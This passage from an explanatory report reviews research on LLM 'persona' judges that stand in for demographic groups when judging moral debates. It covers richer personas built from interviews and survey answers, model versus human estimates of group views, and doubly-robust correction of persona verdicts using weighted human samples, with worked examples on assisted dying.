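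This is the most favourable of these results for persona panels. Wu and colleagues credit the personas and their earlier answers for most of the improvement, but the panel also had discussion and weighting, which the five plain prompts lacked. The comparison therefore can't isolate the personas' effect, and it covers only average ratings of interfaces.

Wu and colleagues kept each persona's rating as well as the average, revealing disagreement that a single score would have hidden. Groups of personas largely agreed on which models made the best interfaces overall but disagreed sharply on particular qualities, such as how much control an interface gave its users.

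Organisers of a moral debate could report the split in the same way, by asking each judge about the main points as well as the verdict. On assisted dying, religious and secular judges might agree that one debater had better evidence about palliative care and disagree only about whether relieving pain can justify ending a life. The people making the decision would then know which part of the dispute more evidence could settle. They would still have to choose a side, but they couldn't claim that the panel had decided for them.

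## Richer personas and correction with human judgments

However organisers combine the verdicts, the result depends on how well the judges match the people they represent. A demographic profile contains little information about a person, so researchers have tried adding an interview with that person, their answers to other questions, or their earlier ratings. Another approach is to use a sample of human verdicts to correct the total for the personas' errors.

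### Interviews

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours on their life story, family, work and views on social issues. Participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes, and again two weeks later.

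In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 150 of the survey's questions as each participant. It never saw the participant's answer to the question it was predicting, and the researchers dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. Participants repeated their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the last column of the table shows each result divided by that figure.

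| What the model knew about the person | Same answer as the person | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always the sample's most common answer) | 59.3% | 75% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Earlier versions of the study reported lower ratios. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* gives 85%, and the abstract of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* gives 83% for interviews, 86% for interviews and surveys together, and 74% for demographics.

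The ratio makes every method look good, because always giving the most common answer scores 75%. A fairer comparison measures how much each method improves on that baseline. Demographics add about one percentage point of accuracy. An interview closes half of the gap between the baseline's accuracy and people's own consistency, and an interview combined with survey answers closes two-thirds.

Organisers might not need the full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. In the interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten.

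The extra information also made the personas less like the default model, which was told nothing about the person. Personas given only demographics agreed with the default model 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, the figures were 64% and 73%. Flattening and caricature both decreased but didn't disappear. The standard deviation of the answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human figure. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology fell from 0.57 among the demographic personas to 0.38 among the richer ones, but it is 0.26 among real people, so even the richer personas were too partisan.

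The richer personas narrowed the gap in accuracy between ideological groups from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points, but widened the gap between people with different levels of religious attendance from 2.7 to 3.9 points. The wider gap could matter in a debate about assisted dying.

Participants and personas in this study took part in five published experiments, including one on how perceived intent affects blame. None involved judging a debate, but they are relevant because a debate is also something people read before they answer. Demographic personas typically exaggerated the experimental effects by a factor of 8.2, and the richer personas by a factor of 4.9. Some of this comes from flattening, because the researchers measured each effect relative to the spread of answers, and a narrower spread makes an effect look larger. Still, even a persona judge built from detailed information about someone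 may react to a persuasive argument much more strongly than that person would.

Richer information didn't help predict what people did in games with real money, such as deciding how much to give another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them. A debate judge has no money at stake, so a verdict is probably closer to a survey answer than to a choice in one of these games.

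Several of the researchers have founded or own shares in companies that develop such simulations. They designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed, but revised the study afterwards.

### Answers to other questions

Survey answers were as useful as interviews overall and more useful for the sections on attitudes, which most resemble a moral debate. Survey answers are also cheaper to collect, and they already exist for many people.

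The Taiwanese study by Ku and colleagues tested how well language models can use such answers to predict a voter's answers to new questions. Each model received five demographic details about a voter and the voter's answers to 28 questions, then predicted the answers to 14 others. The best language model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a random forest trained on the answers that about 960 other voters gave to the same 14 questions.

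The best language model had no training on this survey, but the six-point difference is still larger than it seems. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 46.6% of the time, and the prompts told the language models how the population had answered. The best language model therefore gained 5.5 points from knowing about the individual, less than half of the random forest's 11.7.

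The questions were new to the model, but each topic had at least one related question among the 28. For example, to predict where voters stood between independence for Taiwan and unification with China, the models had the voters' national identity and their views on the pace of each. They still averaged only 23.3% on that question, compared with 56.1% for the random forest. The eleven-point scale makes exact matches harder, but the random forest was scored on the same scale. Ku and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models hedge on the most sensitive question in Taiwanese politics. A persona judge might hedge similarly on abortion or assisted dying.

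Statistical models are more accurate than language models when other people have already answered the question. In the American study, decision trees using demographics and survey answers reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the language model with survey answers. A new debate has no earlier verdicts to learn from, so the language model may be the most accurate option available.

### Past ratings and stated values

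A person's past ratings may be the record closest to the task of judging. Gordon and colleagues' jury system improved much more when it learned from individuals' own ratings than from their groups. Language models also seem limited when they have only group information. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) trained language models to behave as individual annotators and found that demographics alone weren't enough to predict the annotators' ratings.

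Park and colleagues found something similar with survey answers. They further trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the target questions. When profiles included interviews and survey answers, this raised the model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best result in the study. A version trained and tested with only demographics reached 62.2%, since more training can't recover information about a person that the profile never contained.

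A researcher could also use a person's past judgments to write a value profile, a short text about what that person cares about. A Catholic voter's profile might include her belief that life is sacred and her distrust of governments that interfere in medical decisions. She could read and correct the profile, which she couldn't do with a fine-tuned model. It would also need to specify which value takes priority, because the two conflict in a debate on assisted dying.

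Park and colleagues' results give only indirect evidence about value profiles. The short self-descriptions did no better than demographics, but they covered background and personality, not moral views. Bullet-point summaries of the interviews reached 68.7%, almost as high as the full transcripts, so a short text can keep most of the useful information if its source is detailed.

All of these records describe individuals. To represent Catholics in general, organisers would need records from a representative sample of Catholics, with their consent.

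### When a model estimates a group better than people do

Amin and colleagues argue that a model can be the better source for estimating a group's average view. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic, rather than asking them to answer as a member of the group. Crowdworkers answered the same question, some about their own gender and some about another.

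The correct answer was the share of group members who had called the comment toxic themselves. The study covered 120 comments, each rated by about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people. For all three groups, one estimate from a GPT model was more accurate on average than one person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

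The reason is mostly statistical. The expected squared error of an average is its squared bias plus its variance, and the variance follows the same formula as for a panel of correlated judges. One woman's rating is an unbiased sample of women's ratings, but it varies a lot. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, a single yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.24. The average of five women's answers has a variance of 0.048, which gives a typical error of 22 percentage points. A model with a smaller typical error is more accurate than that average.

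This makes the result less surprising and limits it, because 22 points is still a large error. Additional ratings from women would keep reducing the error, while repeated calls to one model mostly repeat its bias. Instruction tuning makes this worse. In a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, tuning reduced the variance of the estimates about 33-fold but increased the average bias from about 1 to 10 percentage points.

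Amin and colleagues therefore expect models to do best when the group is broad, the budget allows only a few human ratings, or the available raters don't belong to the group. People do better for narrow, close-knit groups and for groups that appear less often in training text. On DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that people of varied backgrounds rated for safety, the models' errors grew as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. However, several models did better on Gen Z men than on Gen Z as a whole.

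A model can also get a low error by learning how toxic each comment seems to people in general, without knowing how groups differ. To check for this, the researchers compared the estimated gap between two groups on each comment with the real gap. For the gap between men and non-binary people, estimates from people judging their own group had a correlation of 0.31 with the real gaps, while several models scored below 0.08. For the gap between women and men, the best models did about as well as the people. A panel of persona judges needs to tell groups apart because its purpose is to show where those groups disagree.

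Reasoning before answering sometimes made the estimates worse. For a comment that called all men trash, Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people weren't the target and predicted that 42% of them would find it toxic, but 89% did. The model had switched from estimating how people react to applying a definition of toxicity. Asking a debate judge for written reasoning before a verdict could cause the same switch, so that the model decides which side has the better case instead of estimating what Catholics, for example, would decide.

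Amin and colleagues tested only toxicity and chatbot safety, and warn against extending their conclusion to moral or policy judgments without new evidence.

### Correcting the total with human verdicts

A simple way to involve people is to have a persona judge pass a debate to a person when its confidence is low. Suppose a judge would match its group in 65 of 100 debates. If it passes on 40 debates, and would have matched in only 20 of them, it matches in 45 of the remaining 60, or 75%. But this works only if the judge's confidence tracks its accuracy, and Carro and colleagues found that the model judges they studied were more confident when an answer fitted their assigned belief.

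*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) instead uses human ratings to measure the personas' average error, then subtracts it from the total. The method also allows for a human sample that doesn't resemble the population.

This simplified example uses invented numbers. Organisers want to know what share of a region's Catholics would choose "not wrong" after a debate on assisted dying. Half of these Catholics are under 50. The organisers run personas for the whole population and recruit 100 real Catholics, most of them young.

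| Age | Share of population | Persona support | People recruited | Their support | Human minus persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 80% | 80 | 70% | −10 points |
| 50 and over | 50% | 60% | 20 | 30% | −30 points |

1. Average the persona verdicts over the population: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70%.
2. Give each recruited person a weight, equal to their age group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. This is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger people and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older people.
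3. Take the weighted average of the errors: 0.8 × 0.625 × (−10) + 0.2 × 2.5 × (−30) = −20 points.
4. Add it to the persona average: 70 − 20 = 50%.

The answer is correct if the recruits resemble other Catholics of their age. Without weights, the human sample would have given 62% and the corrected personas 56%.

"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is correct if either the predictions or the weights are correct. If the personas had predicted 95% support in both age groups, the weighted error would have been −45 points and the estimate still 50%. If they had correctly predicted 70% and 30%, the average errors would have been zero, and bad weights would not have changed the estimate. When both the predictions and the weights are wrong, the estimate is off by roughly the product of the two errors, so two small errors produce a very small one.

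In this example, organisers could have reached 50% without any personas by weighting the human verdicts alone. Personas become useful when they predict differences that the weights don't account for, such as those between people of the same age.

The full method doesn't average the raw persona ratings. Guerdan and colleagues first train a statistical model to predict a human rating from the rater's characteristics, the content and the persona's rating, so it can learn to discount a persona that is usually too lenient. If μ is that prediction, Y the human rating and α the weight, the estimate is

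average of μ over the target population + average of α(Y − μ) over the human sample.

They train the model on one part of the human sample and measure its errors on another, then rotate the parts. Testing the model on answers it had already seen would make it seem more accurate than it is.

The weights also correct for people who drop out. Suppose the organisers had invited 40 older Catholics and half had quit because the debate upset them. Each of the 20 who stayed would count double, to stand in for someone who left. Calculating a weight by dividing by an estimated chance of finishing can give unstable results, since an estimate of 1% instead of 2% doubles the weight. Guerdan and colleagues therefore estimate the final weight in one step, which worked better in their tests.

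The most realistic test used 300 DICES conversations, each rated for harmfulness by 25 people on a four-point scale. The researchers varied how far the human sample differed from the target population, how many raters dropped out and how accurate the personas were. On average, the persona ratings alone were off by 0.34 points, the human sample alone by 0.10 and the corrected estimate by 0.02. The corrected method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 86% of the time, below the intended 95%. The best rival method's intervals contained it 40% of the time, and those from personas alone or the human sample alone never did.

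The correction was much better than the alternatives, but its stated margins of error were somewhat too narrow. Most of the "personas" in these tests were real human ratings with artificial errors added. In a smaller comparison using actual models, the estimates were better when the persona ratings correlated more strongly with human ratings. The correlation was 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini.

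### When the correction fails

The method assumes that recorded characteristics capture every relevant difference between the sample and the population. In the example, the weights use only age, so if the older Catholics who volunteered were less devout than those who didn't, the corrected figure would be too high. Dropout causes the same problem if people leave because of a conviction that the organisers didn't measure.

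Participants must also judge in the study as they would in the situation that matters. Catholics who are paid to read a transcript alone might decide differently from Catholics preparing for a referendum, and weighting the responses by age or religion would not correct for that.

The correction applies to averages, so it doesn't make any single persona judge more accurate or its reasons more faithful. Guerdan and colleagues show that the same approach can estimate the variance or median of ratings, including for a subgroup. Organisers could therefore estimate how much a group disagrees on a rating scale even if the personas understate that disagreement, provided the sample includes enough members of the group.

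### How many people it still needs

Guerdan and colleagues don't give a minimum number of human ratings, but ordinary sampling theory gives a rough guide. If persona verdicts correlate with human verdicts at ρ, they can explain at most a share ρ² of the variation in a simple linear prediction. With a random human sample and unlimited persona verdicts, the number of people needed falls from n to about

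n(1 − ρ²).

Without personas, organisers need about 384 people to get a margin of error of five percentage points in an evenly split group. They would need about 313 with the correlation found for GPT-5 and about 364 with the one found for GPT-4o mini. Halving the original 384 would require a correlation of about 0.7. The demographic personas in Wang's European study never had a correlation with individuals above 0.028, so they would reduce the number of people needed by less than one.

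These figures are for one group and one debate. A panel that reports separate results for five groups needs a sample of that size from each. An uneven sample needs more people, because a few heavily weighted individuals account for much of the result. In the example, a sample of 100 has a margin of about 11 points, compared with 9 if it had been half young and half old.

Organisers can save more by averaging over many debates, with a few human verdicts on each, but they would then learn only the personas' average error, not their error in any particular debate. When a company updates its model, organisers can rerun the personas on debates people have already judged, without recruiting anyone new. A new topic needs new human verdicts, since personas that are too lenient on assisted dying might be too strict on immigration.

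No calculation can make up for a group missing from the sample. If nobody aged 50 or over had judged the debate, the weight for older Catholics would be 0.5 divided by zero, and the estimate for them would rest entirely on the personas. Applying the younger group's error to everyone would give 60% instead of 50%, and the mistake could not be detected from the data.
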